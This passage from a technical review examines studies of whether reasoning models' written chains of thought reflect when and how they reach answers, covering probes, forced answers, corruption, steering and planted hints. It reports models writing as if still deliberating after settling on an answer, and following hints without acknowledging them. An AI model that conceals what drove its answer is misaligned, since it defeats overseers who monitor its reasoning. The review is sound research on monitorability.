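3. Rotate the options so that each one appears equally often under every letter, and average the probabilities. If the chain already mentions "option B", changing the original question would make the text contradict itself. It is safer to give the options without letters in the question and attach letters only in the demand. *BayesBench* (2026) does something similar with two options: it adds the question after the evidence, asks it with the labels both ways round, averages the results and then deletes the question.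 The difference between the orderings is worth reporting too, since 0.9 and 0.1 average to the same 0.5 as two undecided readings.
4. Repeat every reading that involves sampling, because a design with single runs cannot measure its own noise, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out. Each repeat should start from a fresh copy of the prefix. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models that answered the same question many times in sequence drifted at first and settled only later.
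5. Give the same prefix to a different model that sees only the text and may decline to answer, and give it the question alone as well. The probe should beat it both times.

### Separating the prompt from the chain

Suppose a researcher follows this protocol on one chain and gets these invented probabilities for the eventual answer, each averaged over the option orders:

| Demand | After step 2 | After step 5 | After step 8 | Mean |
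|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| "So the answer must be" | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| "My answer is" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Each reading is the overall mean plus an effect of the step, an effect of the wording and a remainder:

x = 0.60 + (step mean − 0.60) + (wording mean − 0.60) + remainder

For "The answer is" after step 5, this is 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.35. Squaring the terms of each kind and summing over the nine cells gives 0.42 for the steps, 0.06 for the wordings and 0.01 for the remainder. The total is 0.49, so the steps account for 86% of the variation and the wordings for 12%.

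That is mostly reassuring for changes in belief, because if a wording raises every reading equally, its effect cancels out when we subtract one step from another. Only the remaining variation adds noise to the change. Its variance is 0.01 divided by 4 degrees of freedom, or 0.0025, so a change measured with one wording has a standard error of √(2 × 0.0025) = 0.07. Averaging over three wordings reduces this to 0.04. The rise of 0.40 between steps 5 and 8 is far larger than that. The rise of 0.10 between steps 2 and 5 is only about 2.4 standard errors, and with so few readings it could still be chance.

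The wording matters much more for a commitment point. If commitment means reaching 0.5 and staying there, it occurs at steps 8, 2 and 5 under the three demands.

These cells have no sampling noise if the researcher reads the probabilities directly. If each cell were instead the share of ten sampled answers, sampling would add a variance of up to 0.025, ten times the remainder. The researcher would then need repeated runs to tell that noise from a real interaction between wording and step.

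Reliability also limits how well two kinds of reading can agree. If forced answers have a reliability of 0.9 and a probe has 0.5, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67, even if both measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then suggest an underlying one of about 0.9. This correction assumes that the two readings make independent errors. Sosis's second set of probes had learned the letter bias from the forced answers, so a high correlation between the two would have overstated how well either measured the model's beliefs.

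## When does the model settle on its answer, and does the text show it?

Someone reading a chain of thought sees the model weigh options, correct itself and reach a conclusion. A probe or a forced answer may find that conclusion much earlier. The text in between is then performative, meaning that it treats the question as open after a measurement indicates that the answer is settled. To detect this, researchers have to find both when the answer settles and when a reader could tell. Boppana and colleagues looked for both points in the same chains.

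### Two readings of the model and one of the text

They tested their methods on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, using 528 four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly need recall, and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, which mostly need several steps of reasoning. At each paragraph break in a chain, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: with an attention probe, which can draw on the whole prefix; with a forced answer; and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the question and the text so far.

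On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were far more accurate than the text reader at the start of the chain, but the text reader caught up later. One question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

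On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answer started out much less accurate, and all three predictions improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the models reason genuinely on hard questions and often performatively on easy ones.

Some answers to the hard questions do seem to be available early, though. According to a figure caption, starting accuracy on GPQA-Diamond is near chance, but according to an appendix, DeepSeek-R1's probe and forced answer were both wrong only about 40% of the time at the start. At least one was therefore right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses.

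Which questions are easy depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's accuracy, averaged over the chain, was 55% for the smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion parameters), 73% for the version with 32 billion, and 88% for the full model. The gap between the probe and the text reader was also smaller for the small models, particularly in the first half of the chain. A small model presumably has to work out some answers that a large one can recall. Part of the difference may come from the probes, since many of those for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed, perhaps because their training was unstable.

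### A difference of slopes

Boppana and colleagues summarise the mismatch as a performativity rate. They fit a quadratic curve to each method's accuracy over the chain, take the difference between the slopes of two curves in each 5% of the chain, and average these differences. A rate near zero means the text reader gains accuracy about as fast as the probe or the forced answer.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
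|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The average slope of a curve over the whole chain is just its total rise. If P(x) and M(x) are the fitted accuracies of the probe and the text reader after a fraction x of the chain, the rate comes to

|(P(1) − P(0)) − (M(1) − M(0))|.

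Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reader's rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The rate is |0.15 − 0.60| = 0.45. This equals the gap between them at the start, because both end at the same accuracy.

That makes the rate an odd measure of performance. At the start there is no reasoning to read, so no text could have disclosed the answer. A high rate mainly means that the final answer was predictable before the model reasoned, which is roughly what it means for a question to be easy for that model. If the probe's accuracy stayed at 0.90 and the reader's at 0.30 throughout, the rate would be zero, although this would be the worst case for anyone relying on the text. The accuracy curves are better evidence because they show how long the reader's accuracy takes to reach the probe's. On MMLU-Redux, this happened faster for DeepSeek-R1 than for smaller related models.

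The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond is more than half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The GPQA-Diamond probes came directly from MMLU-Redux, but a poor probe can't fully explain this result, because forced answers need no probe and still give a rate of 0.185.

The text reader's instructions also affect the comparison. Gemini was told not to solve the question, to treat a run through the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early if the text gave no clear direction. The probe could not abstain. Unless the averages exclude abstentions, Gemini scores zero on prefixes where a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. If Gemini had been allowed to solve the questions, the gap between it and the probe would probably have shrunk most where it is now largest.

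The instructions are reasonable for testing whether the text shows that the model has settled on an answer, but they make Gemini too weak a text-only baseline for the probe.

### Backtracking and sudden realisations

If a model writes "wait" or "I see now" when its answer is already settled, the remark suggests a change of mind that isn't happening. To measure how often models do this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the steps at which a model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. They then picked out the MMLU-Redux chains in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. For DeepSeek-R1, 215 of 522 chains qualified, and such remarks were about half as frequent in these (0.020 per step) as in the other chains (0.045). For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 in the qualifying chains and 0.096 in the others.

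Their abstract describes the remarks as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, which is a stronger claim than a factor of two. From DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 remarks per step, given in an appendix, we can estimate that the confident chains contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the remarks. For GPT-OSS, the same calculation puts about 10% of the remarks in the confident chains. Most remarks do fall in the less confident chains, but partly because those chains are longer. A less confident chain also doesn't necessarily contain a large shift, since one where the probe stayed at 70% throughout would be in this group.

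The comparison also does not show that the remarks occur when the belief changes. A hard question could lower the probe's confidence and make the model hedge more, even if individual remarks and shifts are unrelated.

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether remarks occur near probe shifts, which they defined as changes of 20% in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. They looked for remarks within ten steps of each shift. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a probe shift as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and on both sets of questions, remarks predicted later shifts weakly or not at all.

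For GPT-OSS, Boppana and colleagues report in the main text that remarks tend to come before probe shifts. But in an appendix they report that on MMLU-Redux a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, while on GPQA-Diamond remarks were less common after shifts. Changing the threshold or the window altered these patterns substantially. They conclude that remarks and shifts have no consistent local order. A "wait" in a chain is therefore some evidence that the model was unsure during that chain, but little evidence of when.

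### How much of the chain could the model have skipped?

If the model settles on its answer early, stopping it there should lose little accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped each chain when the probe's confidence reached a threshold and took the probe's top option as the answer. Their abstract reports token savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. The body of the paper reports 68% and 50%, with 97% of the model's usual accuracy retained in each case.

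Most of the discrepancy comes from the confidence thresholds, which are 95% for the 68% figure and 80% for the 50% figure. Boppana and colleagues' online summary uses 95% throughout. At that threshold, DeepSeek-R1 saves 68% of its tokens on MMLU-Redux and 33% on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS saves 61% and 26%. The 80% saving in the abstract presumably comes from a lower threshold.

Stopping at this threshold reduced the models' accuracy on MMLU-Redux to 97% and 95% of their usual levels. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1 reached 100.8% of its usual accuracy, but that is only about one more correct answer out of 157 questions.

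### The last change of answer

Another approach uses no text reader and looks only at when the forced answer stops changing. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and treated the last change as the point where the model committed. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B on four tasks: multiple-choice questions, maths problems with one-token answers, writing a search query, and choosing a tool from a list. They counted two search queries as the same answer if their embedding vectors were similar enough.

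On the maths problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed 7.2 times per chain on average. Many changes lasted only a sentence or two, so Datta and colleagues also smoothed the sequence by accepting a new answer only if it held for several sentences in a row. This reduced the average to 1.6. They attribute the brief changes to local instability. That seems plausible, given that Wang and Zhu found models giving intermediate values when stopped in the middle of a calculation. But smoothing would also remove any real doubt that passed quickly.

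Datta and colleagues report in their abstract that Qwen3-4B's answer changes on only 32% of questions. This is an average, and the rate varies greatly between tasks. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one change after smoothing.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Writing a search query | 37 | 20 | 3 |
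| Multiple choice | 33 | 27 | 36 |
| Maths | 77 | 63 | 85 |

The sample had 1,000 tool-selection questions and only 500 maths problems. With equal numbers of each, Qwen3-4B's average would be about 37%. On a typical maths problem the reasoning changed the answer, so "decide early" describes tool selection much better than maths.

The second headline figure is 760 tokens, the average amount Qwen3-4B writes after its last change of answer. This is close to the unweighted average of the four tasks after smoothing (756), and it seems to cover only chains in which the answer changed. For tool selection, that leaves about 12 chains out of 1,000, which determine a quarter of the average. The maths figure, about 1,200 tokens or 52% of the chain, is more reliable.

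Datta and colleagues also tried harder benchmarks, presumably with Qwen3-4B, their default model. The smoothed answer never changed on 49% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, although the model got only 5% of them right. On AIME 2026 competition problems, the model was right 73% of the time, and its answer never changed on only 27%. (Both AIME percentages look like fractions of 11, so the sample may have been tiny.) A model can evidently settle early either because a question is easy or because it has a guess it can't improve. When it settles therefore depends on whether it can make progress by writing, as well as on how difficult the question is.

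The last change of answer can only be identified once the reasoning has ended, which limits how many tokens stopping early can save in practice. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when Qwen3-4B's forced answer already matched its final one. Stopping when the probe detected a match saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. They write that a single probe trained on all four tasks can save 1,000 tokens on maths with a loss of about 4%, but their results table shows a loss of 19 points at that level of savings.

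### The largest jump in confidence

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* has the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, and defines the commitment boundary as the sentence that brings the largest rise in the probability of the model's answer. The paper covers gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, ZebraLogic logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

The rules can give different commitment points for the same chain. In the invented sum with a slip, the last change puts commitment at step 3, where 120 becomes the most probable answer and stays so. If a new answer has to hold for two steps before it counts, commitment moves to step 4. The largest rise in the probability of 120, from 0.45 to 0.95, also comes at step 4.

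For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence in a chain was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence tended to stay near its starting or final level. This is stronger evidence of a sudden shift than finding a boundary, because every chain has a largest rise, even one in which confidence drifts up slowly.

However, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* analyzes only chains where reasoning improved the answer. It drops every chain whose question the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every chain in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The "New World Order" chain would have been dropped. The results therefore can't show how often models settle on an answer before they start reasoning.

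Within this selection, Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the task. The paper concludes that the position depends mainly on the model family and less on difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. But the filter removes each model's easiest questions, and with them much of the variation in difficulty. Some model families may also write longer checks after settling on an answer, which would put the boundary at a smaller percentage of the chain even if the model settled no sooner.

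After the boundary, once the forced answer had stabilised, the models kept writing as if they were still deliberating. Sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common as before it. Two differences between the studies make this easier to reconcile with the earlier finding about backtracking. The filter here leaves out chains that were confident from the start, so the comparison covers only chains where the model was initially unsure. This count also includes every sentence that opens with one of the words, whereas Gemini marked only what it classed as real changes of course.

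*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* calls the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME chains by up to 5 in either direction and then forced an answer. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers there. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 72% and 27%.

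The comparison favours the later text, because in that condition the model could still read an intact derivation from before the boundary. Even so, heavy corruption of the supposedly idle text changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model may simply have copied an altered restatement of its result. More careful experiments than this one are needed to determine whether the written steps cause the answer.

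The paper's early-stopping results depend heavily on finding the right sentence to stop at. With a probe trained to recognise the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept 98% of its usual accuracy on MATH-500 and used 26% fewer tokens. On ZebraLogic, the same probe saved only 6% of tokens, yet accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, presumably because the probe sometimes stopped the model before the boundary.

### Forecasts that reasoning seldom changes

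Forecasting questions, unlike exam questions, have no known answers that a model could have memorised, so it might be expected to need its reasoning more. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter version of Eternis-Forecaster, a pair of Qwen3-style models trained to predict news events from a handful of retrieved articles. Its answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other sets. Its stated confidence hardly depended on whether it had reasoned, with rank correlations of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.78 between the two conditions.

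Sarfati and colleagues describe the forecasts as largely fixed before reasoning begins. The mismatches on a third or more of the questions don't necessarily mean that reasoning changed the forecast, because repeated runs with reasoning also disagree with each other. For the 8-billion-parameter version, even at a temperature of 0.2, only 66% of runs gave the most common answer to their question. But this disagreement also counts against the claim that forecasts are fixed early, because if runs from the same prompt give different answers, the prompt alone hasn't fixed the answer.

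Reasoning mostly strengthened the leading candidate, whose probability rose on 67% of the test questions. When the answer without reasoning was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and ended at the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Overall, it raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The gain was probably small because thinking longer can't supply a missing fact. The smaller forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of the questions whose articles mentioned the correct answer, and on roughly 30% of the rest.

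The same study tested whether the text shows what moved a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the smaller model's prompt and measured the change in its stated probability and in the wording of its reasoning. In 460 cases the probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of these (23%), the wording changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. But in 78.5% of those 107 cases, the output of a probe trained to predict whether the forecast would turn out correct moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

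The probe seems to pick up something that the wording misses, but Sarfati and colleagues measured changes in the reasoning by the overlap of words and characters. A chain could swap "likely" for "unlikely" and score as almost identical. The stated probabilities were averages of only three runs, so some shifts of 0.05 must be due to chance rather than an influence that could appear in the text. The probe could still follow such a shift if it read activations from the same runs. The correlations they compare also come from different sets of cases. The probe's 0.57 covers both the removed articles and a second experiment with fake ones, while the text's 0.22 covers only the removals.

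In that second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues inserted a misleading article into each of 489 prompts. This time the text showed much more clearly what had influenced the answer. The model believed the article and cited it on 81% of the questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Two of this study's authors, Sarfati and Boppana, also worked on the earlier one, so the new results are not an independent check on the exam-question results. An AI agent platform ran the experiments, and the authors reviewed its designs and findings.

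### Settled, or still being checked?

Further reasoning can still be useful after a model has settled on an answer, just as a person who is fairly sure of a bill's total may add it up again. In their online summary, Boppana and colleagues accept that it may be rational for a confident model to keep reasoning if only accuracy matters. They also say that "performative" doesn't imply deception. Training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, so its text only has to help with that, and the reward doesn't encourage it to announce a conclusion early or stop writing.

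When a well-calibrated probe assigns 95% probability to an answer, that answer is still wrong about one time in twenty. If checking the answer corrects half of those errors, accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5%, which is a worthwhile gain when the model isn't penalized for using more tokens. The accuracy losses from early stopping on MMLU-Redux are consistent with this, although some may come from the probe, because its guess replaced the model's own answer.

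Boppana and colleagues' method of selecting the most performative chains also makes real checking hard to detect. A chain qualifies only if the probe's confidence never falls below 90%. If a check uncovers a mistake, that confidence drops and the chain moves to the other group. The confident group therefore contains only checks that found no mistake, and a real check of that kind looks much the same as an empty one.

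*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* similarly concedes that the text after its boundary might help the model calibrate its confidence or handle follow-up questions. Forced answers wouldn't reveal either effect.

This objection is more convincing for some chains than for others. Going through the same four options three times is a strange way to check a recalled term, and the model wrote as though it did not yet know the answer. But one of Boppana and colleagues' examples of genuine reasoning shows that high probe confidence does not always mean the model has settled on an answer. The task was to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had considered each option. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

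## Does the written reasoning cause the answer?

Identifying the sentence at which a model reaches its answer doesn't show that the sentence caused the answer. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) separates this causal question from two others that researchers also call "faithfulness."

### Three senses of faithfulness

Written reasoning is temporally faithful if the model stops writing once its answer is recoverable, logically faithful if the written premises entail the answer, and causally faithful if the visible steps caused the computation that produced the answer. Parekh and Goyal point out that a valid proof can end in a long restatement, which makes it logically but not temporally faithful. A short invalid proof can be temporally faithful without being logically faithful.

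Similarly, suppose a model working on the earlier sum writes 60 × 100 = 6000 and 6000 / 50 = 120, then repeats the check three times. The premises entail the answer, and the model may well have got 120 from the written division, but it kept writing after the answer was available. Another model writes 60 × 100 = 10,500 and immediately answers 120. It doesn't write more than it needs to, but its premises imply 210, since 10,500 / 50 = 210. It presumably reached 120 without using the written product, so the chain also fails the causal test.

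Parekh and Goyal measure performative reasoning only in the temporal sense. They force an answer after each step and count every step after the first correct forced answer as performative. In the invented five-step chain with a slip, the correct answer, 120, first leads after step 1, so they would count steps 2 to 5 as performative, including the step that corrects the slip.

They also trained models to write less of this text, by withholding reward from chains that a probe flagged as performative. On competitive programming problems, the probe flagged 8% of chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after this training, compared with 27% after ordinary training. Accuracy was 18% instead of 21%, a difference of four problems out of 131. The model apparently didn't need much of the flagged text, but training changes the whole model, so this doesn't show what the text did in the original chains.

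### Unmentioned hints

Researchers often plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's output acknowledges using it. This tests disclosure, which *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes from whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They used multiple-choice questions, mostly of types where a chain of thought does little to improve accuracy, such as commonsense questions. They tested eight models, comprising instruction-tuned models such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two reasoning models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B), and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's output.

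In prompts without hints, Lewis-Lim and colleagues had the models answer before the chain of thought and after each step, and tracked the probability of the final answer. The distilled models changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The researchers conclude that distilled models rely heavily on their chains. When the reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to be correcting a mistake.

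The 65% is close to what guessing would produce. A model that guessed blindly at first would change its answer on about 75% of four-option questions and half of yes-or-no questions. The distilled models may know little before they reason, or they may answer poorly when made to answer at the point where they would normally start reasoning. Their probability for the final answer also tended to jump near the end of the chain, often at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the model needed the entire chain, but the jump could come just from the model reading its own stated conclusion.

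They then added a hint pointing to a randomly chosen option, either a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or a metadata tag that listed it as the answer. When the model switched to the hinted option, they had GPT-4.1 judge whether it acknowledged the hint as a reason in its chain of thought. One would expect a model that follows a hint without acknowledging it to favour the hinted option before writing anything. The reasoning models did, and their confidence stayed high and fairly flat even when they acknowledged the hint. In the two smaller distilled models, however, confidence in the hinted option often rose during chains that never mentioned the hint as a reason.

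Text that conceals an influence can therefore still affect the answer. The hint was in the prompt at every measurement and only the amount of text changed, so the text must have changed the forced answer. Macar and colleagues' transplants support this, since chains written under a hint led to the hinted answer even when moved to a prompt without it. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the text has no effect, because different text might have changed the answer.

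### Corruption tests and the answer line

Corrupting a chain tests whether different text would change the answer. If accuracy drops when certain steps contain errors, the model seems to use those steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* shows a problem with this inference when the chain ends with a line such as "The answer is 24."

Qwen2.5-3B answered 97% of grade-school maths problems from GSM8K correctly when it read a complete worked solution, and 6% when it read only the question. Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the last third reduced it to 21%, mostly because this damaged the answer line. With the answer line removed, accuracy was 96% when the other steps were intact and 92% when the last third was corrupted.

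A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

When the answer line was correct, wrong steps had little effect, and the paper concludes that the answer text dominates. But when the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger. So the models did use the steps to some extent, though this was hard to see when the answer line was correct.

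The position of the answer also matters. A wrong last line after correct steps misled Qwen2.5-7B on 59% of problems, but a wrong answer in a header before the question misled it on only 2%. A more forceful last line raised the rate from 59% to 100%. Larger models were mostly more resistant. Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong last line 1% of the time, but Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time. The paper tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so the effect could be small in current frontier models.

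These results cast doubt on studies that give a model a finished chain with altered steps and then ask for the answer. Such studies can overstate the importance of the last steps, because they contain the answer, and understate that of earlier steps, because the model can copy an intact answer line. On synthetic problems whose solutions had no answer line, corrupting the first third of the solution reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%.

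*The Last Word Often Wins* presents one of its comparisons as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' protocol. But after inserting a mistake, Lanham and colleagues let the model write the rest of the chain. This left no old answer line for the model to copy, so their results are much less exposed to this problem.

### Why so few answers were available after one step

The same paper also tested whether models settle on an answer early while they write. Qwen2.5-3B wrote its own chains for 200 GSM8K problems and had to answer after each step. Its accuracy was 1.5% from the question alone, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the whole chain. After the first step, it could answer only 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right (about 4 out of 112), and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 4.1% of its own.

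These tasks are very different from the ones where large models often had their answer before they reasoned, so the two findings may not conflict. GSM8K problems take several calculations, and these small models could solve almost none of them without writing out their reasoning. The answers are also numbers, which are much harder to guess than one of four options. Kudo and colleagues, using probes, likewise found the answers to small arithmetic problems only late in the chain.

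These figures show that the models couldn't state the answer after one step, but not that the outcome was still open, which only resampling could test. So they don't rule out early commitment, although the paper says they do.

### Continuing from a mistake

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had ended in correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The deletion kept the model from copying the old answer line. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 4% of continuations on GSM8K, 22% on MMLU and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these benchmarks was 87%, 75% and 58%. Jia and Mu conclude that the text constrains the answer more on tasks that are harder for the model.

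The paper attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of alteration, but the type matters more than these figures suggest. On the multistep arithmetic questions in BIG-Bench Hard, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, while verbal alterations, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, did so at most 24% of the time. A model may also get a hard question wrong after any edit. Testing it with a harmless rewording of the same step would show how often this happens.

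Jia and Mu read the low figure on GSM8K as a sign that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. But the model can still see the question when it continues, so it can redo the altered step and write correct ones after it. A model that ignores one wrong step may still need to write the right steps, as the Qwen models evidently needed to on the same benchmark.

A stricter test is to alter a step and check whether the model gives the specific answer that the change should produce. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used chains of two to six lookups among invented words. For every step, they prepared an alternative word that would lead to a different, known final answer. When they wrote the alternative into Qwen3-4B's chain and let it continue, the model gave the predicted answer 88% of the time. They also left the text unchanged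 and replaced the step's activations with those from a run that had stated the alternative. The model then gave the predicted answer 77% of the time, compared with 11% when they put the same activations at a random position.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that text edits overstate how much the model's answer depends on a step. However, some of the gap between text edits and patching probably comes from imperfect patching. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which they regard as the upper limit, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases, a lower rate than for text edits. Results for their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, are also inconsistent with a general rule that text matters more on harder tasks, since patching's success rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

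Editing one step at a time can miss steps that matter if other steps repeat the same information. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on 486 medical questions, removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. The steps may have had no effect on the answer, or they may have been redundant. For example, if a chain states 60 × 100 = 6000 twice, removing either statement leaves the other, so both look unnecessary even if the answer depends on one of them being there.

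### Steering an answer formed before the chain

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) intervened on models' activations to test whether an answer formed before the chain of thought influences the final one. They gave four yes-or-no tasks to five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from a few premises.

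For each layer, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token before the chain over questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then predicted the answer to a new question from how closely the model's activations aligned with w. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social acceptability, and 0.81 to 0.96 on sport. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where chains generally improved accuracy most.

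To test for causal influence, Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to its activations at every token after the prompt, to push it towards the wrong answer. As a control, they added a vector of the same size in a random direction at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the control for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. But strong steering made outputs unreadable, and random directions eventually changed about half of the answers, as expected if the model had started guessing.

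The written reasoning often changed along with the answer. One model, steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, wrote that he was a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when a model states false premises that support the new answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. For example, a steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

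They argue that such carefully chosen false premises show the model reasoning intact toward a fixed answer, rather than general damage. Their own classification makes this less convincing. In a random sample of 200 changed answers, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as confabulation. In another 40, the premises were true but didn't support the conclusion, and in 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them. The sample includes strongly steered outputs, so weak steering may do less damage.

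The cases with true premises suggest that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. But the researchers were still adding w when the model wrote its final answer, so they may simply have pushed it towards the word "yes" or "no" at that point. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. Until someone does so, the experiment shows only that a direction available before the chain can influence the answer, not that an early answer normally passes through the chain to the final one.

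A model's early answer can also change in response to the chain. Cox and colleagues found that replacing the chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, so the models hardly needed a chain to answer these questions. But substituting a misleading chain on the anachronism task changed between 52% and 78% of answers.

The results may not apply to reasoning models. With GPT-OSS-20B, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with the random control on all four tasks.

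### Correct solutions that models doubt

Reasoning models can also resist text inserted into their chains. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave AIME 2024 competition problems to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (a 70-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen) and to the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR. They split each chain into thoughts at the words "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each thought in turn, they inserted the full correct solution, including the answer, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue.

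After reading the solution, the models often wrote many more tokens, and sometimes discarded it and gave a wrong answer. In one case, a model accepted the correct answer nearly 3,000 tokens after reading it, and only "given the time I have". Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues saw only two cases in which a model consistently accepted the solution from a certain thought onwards. They conclude that the models struggle to recognise valid solutions and that their chains may not reflect genuine reasoning.

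Doubt seems reasonable here, though, because the model has no guarantee that the inserted solution is correct, and the researchers usually introduced it with "Alternatively", which presents it as one more idea to consider. To test whether the models can tell good solutions from bad ones, researchers would also have to insert equally polished wrong solutions and compare the acceptance rates.

The experiment shows that an answer written in the chain does not always determine the model's final answer. The small models that copied a wrong last line had to answer immediately, while the models in this experiment could keep checking. An intervention can therefore have a large effect on a forced answer but a small effect on the answer the model reaches if it continues.

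### Crediting a sentence with a change of belief

In the invented reasoning chain with a slip, the probability that the model answers 120 when forced to answer rises from 0.10 to 0.45 after the sentence that corrects 10,500 to 6,000. Before concluding that the sentence caused the rise, a researcher should check that the rise appears under several wordings of the demand for an answer, exceeds the random variation between repeats, and doesn't also follow a neutral sentence of the same length.

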